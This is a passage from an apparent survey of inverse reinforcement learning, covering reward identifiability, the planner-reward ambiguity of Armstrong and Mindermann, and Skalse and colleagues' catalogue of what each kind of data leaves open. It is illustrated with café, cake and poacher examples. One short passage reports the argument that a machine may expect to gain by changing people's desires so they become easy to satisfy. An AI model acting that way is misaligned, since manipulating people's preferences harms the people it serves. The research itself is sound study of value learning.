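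Observing a noisy expert in two environments is usually enough to determine the reward up to a constant added to all rewards, which never affects behaviour in this setting. Cao and colleagues write the reward in each environment using separate unknown state values, then set the two expressions equal for every state and action. With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations in 2n unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, the solution is unique up to that constant.

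The early-closing café from the economists' example, without the hill, shows how this works. The person has Reward 1 and is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1. On days with the 50% chance of closing, the gap at home falls from 0.9 to 0.62, so the person goes to the café 65% of the time instead of 71%. The gap in the café falls from 1.9 to 1.31, so the person stays there 79% of the time instead of 87%.

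The immediate rewards are the same on both kinds of day, so the changes in the gaps must come from future rewards. The gap at home fell by 0.28 because the café's lead in value over home has shrunk. The gap in the café fell by 0.59, which is the same 0.28 plus another 0.31 because staying there now ends at home half the time. That 0.31 must equal 0.9 × 0.5 times the café's lead, so the lead is 0.69. Future rewards therefore account for the whole gap at home (0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62). This means walking to the café and waiting at home have the same immediate reward, which rules out Reward 2, where the reward for walking is 9 higher.

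The accuracy of this answer depends on how different the environments are. The last step divided the extra loss by 0.9 times the chance of closing, so any error in the loss is divided by the same amount. With a 50% chance of closing, an error of 0.1 in the extra loss becomes an error of 0.22 in the café's lead. With a 1% chance, it becomes an error of 11, which makes the estimate useless because the lead is only about 1. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that equations with a unique solution may still be too unstable to use with real estimates. An observer should therefore check both that the reward is identifiable and how much the equations magnify errors.

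*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if the observer can shape the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second and get the same function. Suppose the person in the café example also enjoys sunshine, and their actions don't affect the weather in either environment. A potential attached to sunny days changes the value of every action by the same amount, so it never affects their choices, and the observer cannot learn how much they like sun. This is harmless unless a machine uses the reward to decide something like where the person should live.

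Two people with the same reward but different levels of patience (discount factors) can also serve as the two environments. The café equations then have a unique solution as well. Cao and colleagues found that different discount factors always suffice in a class of one-dimensional control problems with quadratic rewards, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this case separately and extends the analysis to three environments. In practice, the observer would have to know both discount factors and have some reason to believe that the two people want exactly the same thing.

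A second environment also makes the model testable. Some reward always fits a single policy, but there may be no reward that fits both policies. In that case, either the person's goals differ between the environments or the model of their behaviour is wrong. A second environment still doesn't separate the scale of the reward from the temperature. If the person has the same unknown β in both environments, doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves both policies unchanged.

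### Restricting the reward instead

An observer with only one environment has to make assumptions about the reward instead. Most rewards violate these assumptions, so they are stronger than a normalisation, such as fixing the reward of a reference action, which only picks one candidate.

Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that a known end date can provide variation if the reward stays the same in every period. Behaviour changes as the end approaches, so each number of remaining periods works like a new environment. Suppose the person starts at home and makes two choices, and nothing afterwards counts. In the last period, only immediate rewards matter. With Reward 1, a person still at home is indifferent between the two actions and picks each half the time. With Reward 2, they go to the café for the 9, even though they will never sit there. Shaping becomes visible in behaviour because the final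 potential, which shrinks to zero over an endless future, now counts.

The choice in the first period then shows how much better it is to spend the last period in the café than at home, which connects the rewards in the two places. Cao and colleagues generalised the condition to require that the person can reach every state from the start in the same number of steps. When outcomes are not random, this holds if the person can wait at the starting point and reach every other state within d steps. The observer then needs a horizon of d + 1 periods, which is two in the café example. If the person has nowhere to wait, two round trips whose lengths have no common factor are also enough, but the horizon must be longer. Their example with three states and round trips of two and three steps needs seven periods.

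The method fails if the world alternates strictly between two groups of states, such as day and night, because adding c to every daytime reward and subtracting c/γ from every nighttime reward never changes a choice. The reward must also stay constant over time. If it can change, there is again one free number for every state in every period, which is consistent with Magnac and Thesmar's earlier finding that a known end date alone is not enough. The observer also has to know what the final state is worth to the person and watch many complete runs instead of one long one.

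Another restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues used it in 2018 to learn rewards that carry over to new dynamics. Two states are linked if, from some common starting state, one action can lead to the first and another action to the second. Cao and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic environment, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of such links connect all the states. They found Fu and colleagues' original condition ambiguous, and too weak on some readings. For example, if only one action were possible, all the states might seem connected, but behaviour would reveal nothing about the reward.

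The café meets the linking condition because the person can reach either place from home. Under a state-only reward, a gap of 0.9 at home means that a period in the café is worth exactly 1 more than a period at home, whereas a perfect expert's choices revealed only that it was worth at least as much.

But a state-only reward predicts the same gap in both places, because the actions then differ only in where they lead. The person with Reward 1 has gaps of 0.9 and 1.9, so the observer can see that the assumption is false. It is a better assumption than most because it can be tested this way. When it fails, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the state values that make the reward depend on the action as little as possible. A good fit doesn't show that the assumption is true, because if a state-only reward fits, so do all its shaped versions, and a person who dislikes the walk may have one of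 those.

A third approach is to look for simple explanations. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider people whose goals change during the record, which makes the ambiguity worse because the reward has free parameters at every moment. Their algorithm looks for the reward that changes as few times as possible. It works backwards from the end of the record, extending a single reward over the longest interval it fits before starting a new one. Shehab and colleagues proved that this minimises the number of changes and that a computer can do it in reasonable time. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, split the record at moments when they knew the target had changed.

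Shehab and colleagues also offer a version that minimises the number of features needed to describe all the rewards, though they have to approximate this problem to solve it efficiently. Both versions rely on people's goals being simple. Someone whose tastes drift a little every day would appear to switch suddenly between a few fixed goals, if such a reward fits. Several rewards may also share the minimum number of changes, in which case the algorithm picks one of them.

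### Choosing what to observe

Recent work combines new environments with other kinds of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* considers a teacher who knows the reward and wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible. The teacher can give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory, or stop the machine partway through. The paper treats each of these as an error-free statement that one trajectory is at least as good as another.

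The best type of feedback depends on how much is available. With five pieces of feedback of a single type, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. A demonstration is better than every alternative the person could have chosen, so it imposes many conditions on the reward at once, while the other types impose one each. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Comparisons can rank trajectories that a good demonstrator would never take.

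The paper's algorithm first chooses environments whose conditions complement each other, then looks for feedback within them that takes little effort to give. In environments the learner had not seen, the resulting rewards had substantially lower regret than those from a teacher who spread the same budget evenly. This supports using varied environments, although an even spread is a weak baseline. The teacher also has an easier task than Amin and Singh's observer, because the teacher already knows the intended reward, while the observer must choose the next maze without knowing it. And because the analysis assumes error-free feedback, it cannot use the information that noise provides about the strength of preferences.

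In a game, the observer can vary their own behaviour instead of the environment. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds with Boltzmann-type noise. Their main application is a reserve where rangers patrol and poachers respond.

Suppose the rangers patrol on half of all days, and a poacher decides whether to enter without knowing which days those are. One poacher gains 2 on a day without a patrol and loses nothing on a day with one. Another gains 10 on a day without a patrol and loses 8 on a day with one. Entering is worth 1 on average to both, so if staying away is worth 0 and β is 1, both enter on 73% of days. If the rangers increase their patrols to 80% of days, the average falls to 0.4 for the first poacher, who still enters on 60% of days, and to −4.4 for the second, who enters on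 about 1%. Because both poachers enter equally often under the old schedule, the rangers could not have learned from it whether more patrols would work, however long they watched.

Bergerault and colleagues proved that some games have this problem whichever fixed policy the leader uses. In those games, even with unlimited observations under a fixed policy, no algorithm can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss will fall below a certain positive level. Their method instead keeps changing the leader's policy, choosing policies that should reveal the most about the follower. The leader's loss then falls in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

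The method only needs to find a reward that leads the leader to a good policy, which is a weaker goal than recovering the follower's actual reward. It still requires knowing the temperature and the features that determine the follower's reward. It also assumes that the follower responds sincerely to each trial policy. A poacher who realised that the rangers were experimenting might stay away during heavy patrols to make them look effective or, more plausibly, enter during them to make them look pointless.

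### Imperfect demonstrators without a model of their errors

A frequency of 71% implies a gap of 0.9 only if people's errors have the assumed exponential form. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces this assumption with a declared limit on how much return each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy.

The paper gives a simple condition under which adding a demonstrator must shrink the feasible set. The rewards are scaled to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. If the earlier demonstrators covered 10 pairs and the new one spends 20% of their time on others, any limit below 0.2/10 = 0.02 is enough. Intuitively, when a competent person does something new, it is probably worth doing.

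Knowing that a demonstrator loses at most a certain amount rules out every reward under which they would lose more. For the set to shrink to the right rewards, each seriously wrong reward must push at least one demonstrator over their limit. Mediocre demonstrators can achieve this, provided that their behaviour is varied enough and the limits are tight.

The paper also constructs cases in which maximum-entropy learning and another standard method, based on ranking the demonstrators, retain a fixed error while the new method's error bound becomes arbitrarily small. Methods that maximise the likelihood of the data tend to give a high reward to whatever people do often, including common mistakes. These cases show that the failure can happen but not how often, although the new method also did better in the paper's experiments with grid worlds and language models.

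The observer has to supply the limits, instead of the temperature, from outside the demonstrations. A limit that is too loose excludes almost no rewards, while one that is too strict, because someone has overestimated a demonstrator's skill, can exclude the true reward.

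## When the person's rationality is also unknown (2015–2026)

Every method so far assumes something about how people err, even if only a limit on how much reward they lose through their errors. Around 2015, researchers began to ask what an observer can learn without such an assumption. This ambiguity is much worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, because an observer who knows nothing about a person's rationality cannot rule out any reward function.

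### Repeated mistakes look like preferences

Suppose the café sells cake. A slice gives the person immediate pleasure worth 5 and discomfort worth −8 the next day, so it is worth −3 overall. They eat a slice on every visit and always say afterwards that they regret it.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models such people with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. If k = 1, an outcome tomorrow counts for half its value and one the day after for a third. The day before a visit, the slice is worth 5/2 − 8/3 ≈ −0.17, so the person plans to skip it. At the counter it is worth 5 − 8/2 = 1, so they eat it. An exponential discounter never changes their mind like this, because each extra day of delay shrinks both terms by the same factor.

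An observer who assumes exponential discounting and random errors concludes that the person is better off with the cake. The more reliably the person gives in, the stronger this preference appears. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

Their program infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one test, a person ate at a donut shop on two occasions. On a third, they took a long route that avoided walking past a donut shop and ate at a vegetarian café. A model that leaves out temptation would infer a preference for donuts and treat the café visit as noise. The program instead treats the detour as evidence that the person expected to be tempted, and it put the probability that they prefer the café at 59%. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes,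 54% also thought the person preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show that most people reason like the model, but many of them did not equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one.

In a 2015 post called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thought that even then, finding a reasonable approximation to what the person wants was a wide-open problem. A perfect model of behaviour lets a machine copy the person. To do better than the person, the machine also needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and more accurate predictions don't provide that. He therefore called the model of these mistakes "the main affair". He thought a simple one might be good enough for driving from one place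 to another, but doubted that it would be for designing a city or running a company.

### Any reward fits some planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that such an observer can infer little. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and includes the person's biases. The observer knows the policy π exactly and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

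Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Observing the person in more environments removes much of the ambiguity when the planner is known, but it doesn't help here. The observer already knows what the person would do in every state, and the states can cover any number of environments.

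Here are five pairs that fit the person who eats cake. The first is the explanation most people would give.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What a machine with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Takes the option with the highest value after hyperbolic discounting | Cake gives 5 now and −8 tomorrow | Help the person skip the cake |
| Indifferent | Returns the observed behaviour for any reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since all outcomes are equal |
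| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does in each state, 0 for anything else | Keep everything as it is |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does in each state, 0 for anything else | Prevent everything the person now does |
| Reversed temptation | Takes the option with the lowest value after hyperbolic discounting | Cake gives −5 now and 8 tomorrow | Serve cake at every visit |

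The person may say they regret eating the cake, but this does not rule out any of these pairs, because speaking is also behaviour. Under the greedy pair, for example, the person gets a reward of 1 for eating the cake and another 1 for saying they regret it.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. These pairs can be built for any policy and contain no information about the person beyond the policy itself. Reversed temptation comes from a different construction, which works on any pair. If the negative of a planner is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. Someone who competently pursues what they want therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and acts against it just as competently.

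A machine acting on the person's behalf therefore cannot guarantee low regret. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues. If M is the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward function, then every policy has a regret of at least M/2 under some reward function.

To see why, take a reward function R whose best and worst possible returns differ by M. The machine's return under R lies somewhere between them. If R is the true reward, the machine's regret is the distance from its return to the best one. If −R is the true reward, the best and worst policies swap places, so its regret is the distance to the worst one. The two distances add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more, and the observer can't rule out either reward.

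For example, suppose a machine must decide whether to serve the cake. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A machine that always serves cake has a regret of 2, the largest possible, if the person is better off without it. A machine that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 either way, and no policy has a better worst case. The theorem doesn't give the probability of the worst case, which depends on how plausible the observer finds each pair.

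### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange pairs. Scientists usually rely on simplicity to choose among the endless explanations that fit their data.

They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program for the person's policy is a million bits long. A program for any pair that fits the policy can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so it can't be much shorter than a million bits. But the programs for the degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than that. The indifferent pair needs the program for the policy, an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero. The greedy pair needs the program for the policy, a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever action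 the policy takes, and a short search for the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs the same code with two minus signs added.

They call a programming language reasonable if steps like these add at most c bits, for some small c. They prove that in a reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair that fits, and that reversing a pair changes its complexity by at most c bits. A preference for short programs therefore can't distinguish the temptation pair from reversed temptation, even though one leads a machine to withhold the cake and the other to serve it.

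One objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language designed for the purpose, the single character "0" could stand for the correct planner and reward, while every other pair could take millions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Their own definition makes the theorem easy to prove, so their argument depends on whether ordinary languages meet it. They seem to, since ignoring an input, finding a maximum and changing a sign all take little code in common languages. Someone who designed a language to favour the correct pair would also have to know that pair first.

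Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Penalising slow programs counts against the greedy planner, which has to run the policy once for every possible action, but not against the indifferent pair, which runs it only once. A small change to the code also removes the delay for the other two pairs if the planner can read the reward's program. Limiting only the reward's complexity leaves the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it still allows a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest. There is no reason to think that a sensible pair would be simpler than this mixture.

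*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares the problem with physics. A theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts can't be refuted without also refuting general relativity. This doesn't matter to physicists, who can use either theory for predictions. Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also always make the same predictions, but a machine may act very differently depending on which one it uses. A commenter on the post gave the example of a person who drinks coffee but doesn't take heroin. One explanation is that they drink coffee by mistake and would rather not. Another is that they are mistaken in not taking heroin, because they would want it once they had tried it.

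### What is proved and what is argued

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex, and they support this with arguments about people.

They first argue that a full account of human bias is more intricate than it seems. In anchoring experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner has to get the size of every such effect right for every individual. But this doesn't yet support the conjecture, because the policy already contains these effects and every pair has to reproduce the policy.

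The conjecture holds only if the sensible pair contains information that isn't in the policy. As evidence, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people change their assessments of their own values when the order of the questions changes. Choosing one account over the others would then take extra information, but it is unclear how much. Picking one of a thousand equally good accounts takes only about 10 bits, which could easily be less than c. Finally, they argue that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule to separate wants from errors without finding one.

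A NIPS 2018 reviewer raised a related objection to an earlier version, which had assumed a specific amount of extra complexity. The reviewer found this assumption strong and unjustified, and noted that the theorem might prove little without an upper limit on the constant, but raised the score after reading the reply. Another reviewer complained that the paper made such strong claims about human behaviour without including experiments with people.

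The paper's conclusion doesn't depend on whether the conjecture is true. If it is true, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs. If it is false, the sensible pair is about as simple as the degenerate pairs and its own reversal, so the observer still needs some other reason to choose it.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes. Since the theorem also applies to these judgments, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient. They relate this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

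In the cake example, suppose the observer assumes that when someone says they regret an action, a better alternative was available. That eliminates the indifferent pair, where all actions are equally good, the greedy pair, where the person always does the best thing, and reversed temptation, where a slice is worth 3 more than skipping it. The anti-greedy pair remains possible because it makes everything the person does a mistake, including eating the cake. The observer can eliminate that pair too by also assuming that most actions people don't regret are not mistakes.

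So two modest assumptions eliminate all four strange pairs, but they don't identify the reward, since a slice worth −30 would also satisfy them with a suitable planner. The assumptions can also be false. Somebody who is glad they ate the cake might say they regret it because their friends are on a diet, and the machine would then withhold something the person wants. Speech in general can be very informative, but only once the observer has assumed something about when people say what they mean.

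de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, suggests using the connections between values. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, she probably values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. A machine that learns one of these values can infer the other, and can go on to predict her attitude to things she has never encountered. This should help a machine generalise from limited evidence. It doesn't replace a normative assumption, because reversing all of Miriam's values would leave the connections intact. She would want the flu, dislike the vaccine for preventing it, and get vaccinated because she defeats her own aims. But if the observer can assume that she doesn't want to be ill, the connections extend that assumption to many other values.

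Another possibility is to look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is acting confident. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want him to win. If she wants the money, she might be running a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants Bob to win, the program might estimate her chance from his manner and call if it is below a half. Alice calls in either case, but anyone who can read the code can tell which motive she has.

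This works only if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Signals in a brain have no labels, so somebody would have to work out what each one represents. That may be an easier problem, and experiments could perhaps test some of the assumptions it requires. Christiano was less hopeful. He thought cognitive science might provide an answer but was much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

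The choice of planner also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertisement makes a person order cake more often. They may still be rational and now want more cake, or they may want what they always did and the advertisement has overridden their planner. Both explanations fit the person's behaviour with and without the advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that gives even a small probability to the first kind of explanation may expect to gain by changing people, because it can give them desires that are very easy to satisfy.

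### Learning the planner from known tasks

If a person's goals in some tasks are already known, their choices in those tasks show how they plan. A program can learn a model of that planning and use it to infer the person's rewards in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network as the planning model.

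They simulated twelve demonstrators who moved around 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and others misjudged risks. Half of the twelve also chose with Boltzmann noise. The program had 8,000 demonstrations, of which 7,000 came with the true reward. A second version was given no rewards and assumed that the demonstrators were close to optimal. It started from a network trained on simulated perfect agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table gives the reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

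| Planner used to infer the reward | Average of all 12 | Perfect demonstrator | Noisy but unbiased demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect agents | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network started from perfect agents, then adjusted | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network adjusted from no starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
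| Exact calculation for a near-perfect agent | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

The network with no starting point had neither known rewards nor an assumption that the demonstrator was competent, and its inferred rewards were almost useless. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls in the grids, it predicted 72% of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the network that started from perfect agents. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and it supports Christiano's warning that better predictions don't separate wants from mistakes.

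Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with an approximate network. That is true for the perfect demonstrator, where the exact calculation scored 98%. The exact calculation also did well with most of the noiseless biased demonstrators, probably because finding the best square is enough in this task. But it scored only 9% with a noisy demonstrator, and on average both learned planners beat it. An exact model is therefore better when its assumptions are nearly right, but riskier than a learned one when they may be badly wrong.

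In practice, the main difficulty is that the person must plan the same way in new tasks as in the tasks where their goal is known. A chess player presumably wants to win, so their games could reveal how far ahead they plan. But someone who plans ten moves ahead in chess may still eat cake they had decided to avoid. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and they tested their method only on simulated people.

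They recommend a middle ground between learning everything and relying on a fixed model. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, offers one version, in which the person plans a little, acts and then plans again. An observer with this model can infer the person's goal even when the plan fails. Knowing a person's bias can even make their goal easier to infer than a rational person's. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer can learn from this only by knowing that the person is an optimist.

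### Demonstrators who are still learning

People also make mistakes because they are new to something. A visitor who has just discovered the café may try several cakes before settling on one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. They assume only that the mistakes become less important over time, not that the person has a fixed way of choosing.

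Abdel Sadek and colleagues' weaker assumption is that the learner has "no regret", meaning that the average loss per choice goes to zero. The observer can then find the best action by predicting that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's. But the observer may never learn anything else. Someone who orders chocolate cake on every visit has no regret whether chocolate is worth 1 and carrot 0, or both are worth ½. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can make the average error in the inferred rewards go to zero.

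Under the stronger assumption, the learner chooses with Boltzmann noise, and the learner's estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. The observer can then treat the choice frequencies over the whole record like those of a fixed Boltzmann-rational person, because early mistakes matter less as the record grows. When the learner's average error falls in proportion to 1/√T after T choices, the observer's error falls at about the same rate. Rare actions slow this down, because the error bound is divided by the frequency of the least common one. The observer still has to know β, and the ambiguity from potential shaping remains in tasks with several states.

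These results relax the assumption of a fixed, nearly optimal person, but they don't cover lasting biases. The person who always gives in to cake loses 3 on every visit and never improves. An observer who mistook this person for a no-regret learner would conclude that eating the cake was the best choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that a perfect Boltzmann learner isn't a realistic model of limited human reasoning. They also leave open whether an observer can match such a learner's choice probabilities at a similar rate.

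### Beliefs that stand in for rewards

A false belief can last as long as a bias. De Font-Reaulx describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. Evans and colleagues found that people readily consider such explanations. They showed participants someone taking a long route to the vegetarian café and mentioned that a noodle shop on the way was closed. Some participants suggested that the person had been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Participants gave explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than ones based on temptation.

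A difference in beliefs can exactly offset a difference in rewards. Suppose the walk to the café has a reward of −1, staying at home is worth 0, and the person goes on 73% of days. With a β of 1, going must be worth 1 more than staying. If p is the chance they give to the café being open and u is what a visit is worth to them, then pu − 1 = 1, so pu = 2. Someone who thinks the café is open half the time and values a visit at 4 behaves exactly like someone who is sure it is open and values a visit at 2.

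If the café is actually open half the time, an observer who assumes the person's beliefs are correct will infer a value of 4. Suppose a machine can spend 3 on a taxi to another café that is certain to be open. The trip gains 1 if the value is 4 and loses 1 if it is 2. The observer's assumption therefore determines whether the machine orders the taxi, although both explanations fit the person's record perfectly.

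In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning methods, Rawat and Rust (2026) note that an observer who knows the reward, as with tennis players who serve to win, can infer the players' beliefs from their choices. An observer who instead assumes that beliefs are correct can infer the reward.

In the café example, an observer could separate the two explanations by telling the person that the café is open only half the time. Someone who already thought so would still go on 73% of days, while someone who had been sure it was open would now value the outing at 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 and go on only 50% of days. This test works only if the person believes what they are told.

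An observer who knows both a person's beliefs and their reward must still decide which of the person's desires to serve. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help someone smoke if they want to only because they wrongly believe that smoking hardly affects their health. He leaves the question open.

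## A catalogue of what each kind of data leaves open (2022–2023)

Inferring a person's reward from their behaviour is much easier when the observer knows how the reward produces the behaviour. Some ambiguity still remains, and its exact extent depends on the kind of data. Earlier work had measured this ambiguity for some kinds of demonstrations but not for comparisons, which were already a popular source of data. Skalse and colleagues worked it out for most common kinds of data in a single framework, so anyone choosing a kind of data can look up what it would leave open.

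### Ranking data sources and uses

A data source f and a use g are both functions of the reward. The function f groups rewards that produce the same data, and g groups rewards that lead to the same result. The data suffice for the use when every group of f fits inside a single group of g. Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g and call f "no more ambiguous than" g.

Because sources and uses are the same kind of object, the relation can also rank two sources. If f ≤ g but not g ≤ f, then f reveals strictly more about the reward than g does. Some pairs cannot be ranked, because each source distinguishes some rewards that the other does not.

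Anything calculated from f alone is at least as ambiguous about the reward as f is. For example, the values of the actions determine how far each one falls short of the best. These shortfalls determine how often a Boltzmann-rational person takes each action, and those frequencies determine which action is best. Each calculation can make more rewards indistinguishable, but it can't separate rewards that were already indistinguishable. So if action values are too ambiguous for some purpose, the shortfalls, the frequencies and the best action are too.

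### Changes that leave the data the same

Skalse and colleagues describe the groups by listing the changes to a reward that leave each kind of data unchanged. One is potential shaping, but only some potentials qualify when the data compare whole trajectories. Shaping subtracts the potential of a trajectory's first state from its return, so comparisons stay the same if every possible starting state has the same potential. Rewards 1 and 2 meet this condition if the person always starts at home, but not if the person sometimes starts in the café, where the potential is 10 instead of 0.

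Redistribution over next states affects actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the café has moved out of town and the person has to drive. The drive ends in an arrival with probability 0.9 and in a crash with probability 0.1, and nothing afterwards counts. If arriving gives 1 and crashing gives −5, a drive is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If arriving gives 0 and crashing gives 4, it is worth 0.1 × 4, which is also 0.4. In general, R₂ is a redistribution of R₁ if

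E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)] for every state s and action a,

where E averages over the next states s′ with their actual probabilities. Someone who can only decide whether to drive makes the same decision under both rewards, although the second describes a person who likes to crash.

Masking lets the rewards of certain steps vary freely. A mask of impossible steps covers those that the dynamics rule out, such as waiting at home and ending up in the café. This mask is a special case of redistribution, because a step with probability zero doesn't affect the average. A mask of unreachable steps also covers those that are possible in principle but can't be reached from the usual starting states.

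An optimality-preserving change keeps the same best actions and can alter everything else. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as picking an arbitrary new value Ψ(s) for each state and then adjusting the rewards to respect these values:

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is a best action under R₁.

In the original café example, suppose Ψ is 5 at home and 20 in the café. Going to the café must then give 5 − 0.9 × 20 = −13, and sitting there must give 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2. Waiting at home can give anything below 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, say 0, and leaving the café can give anything below 20 − 0.9 × 5 = 15.5, say 15. Under this reward the person hates walking to the café and loves leaving it, yet the best policy is still to go and stay. A noisy person would behave differently than under the original reward, because each mistake now lowers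 the discounted return by 0.5, instead of by 0.9 at home and 1.9 in the café.

The remaining changes concern scale. Positive linear scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A zero-preserving monotonic transformation keeps the rewards in the same order and zero at zero, but can change the gaps between them unevenly, for example by turning rewards of 0, 1 and 3 into 0, 1 and 1.5.

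### The results

The table shows what unlimited data of each kind leaves open in one fixed environment, assuming the observer knows the temperature of any noise. A fragment is any finite piece of a trajectory, including a single step or no steps. Whole trajectories begin in one of the usual starting states and never end. The last column shows whether every reward that fits the data leads to optimal behaviour from those starting states.

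| Data | What stays open | Enough for an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each action | Redistribution over next states | Yes |
| Optimal policy | Any optimality-preserving change | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential in all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
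| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The same, plus linear scaling | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps, plus anything from linear scaling to all zero-preserving monotonic transformations, depending on the environment | Not always |
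| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least as much as lotteries; full extent unknown | Not always |

The entry for optimal policies assumes that the person takes each action that ties for best at least some of the time. Without this assumption, an action the person never takes might be just as good as the ones they do take, and the all-zero reward would fit again.

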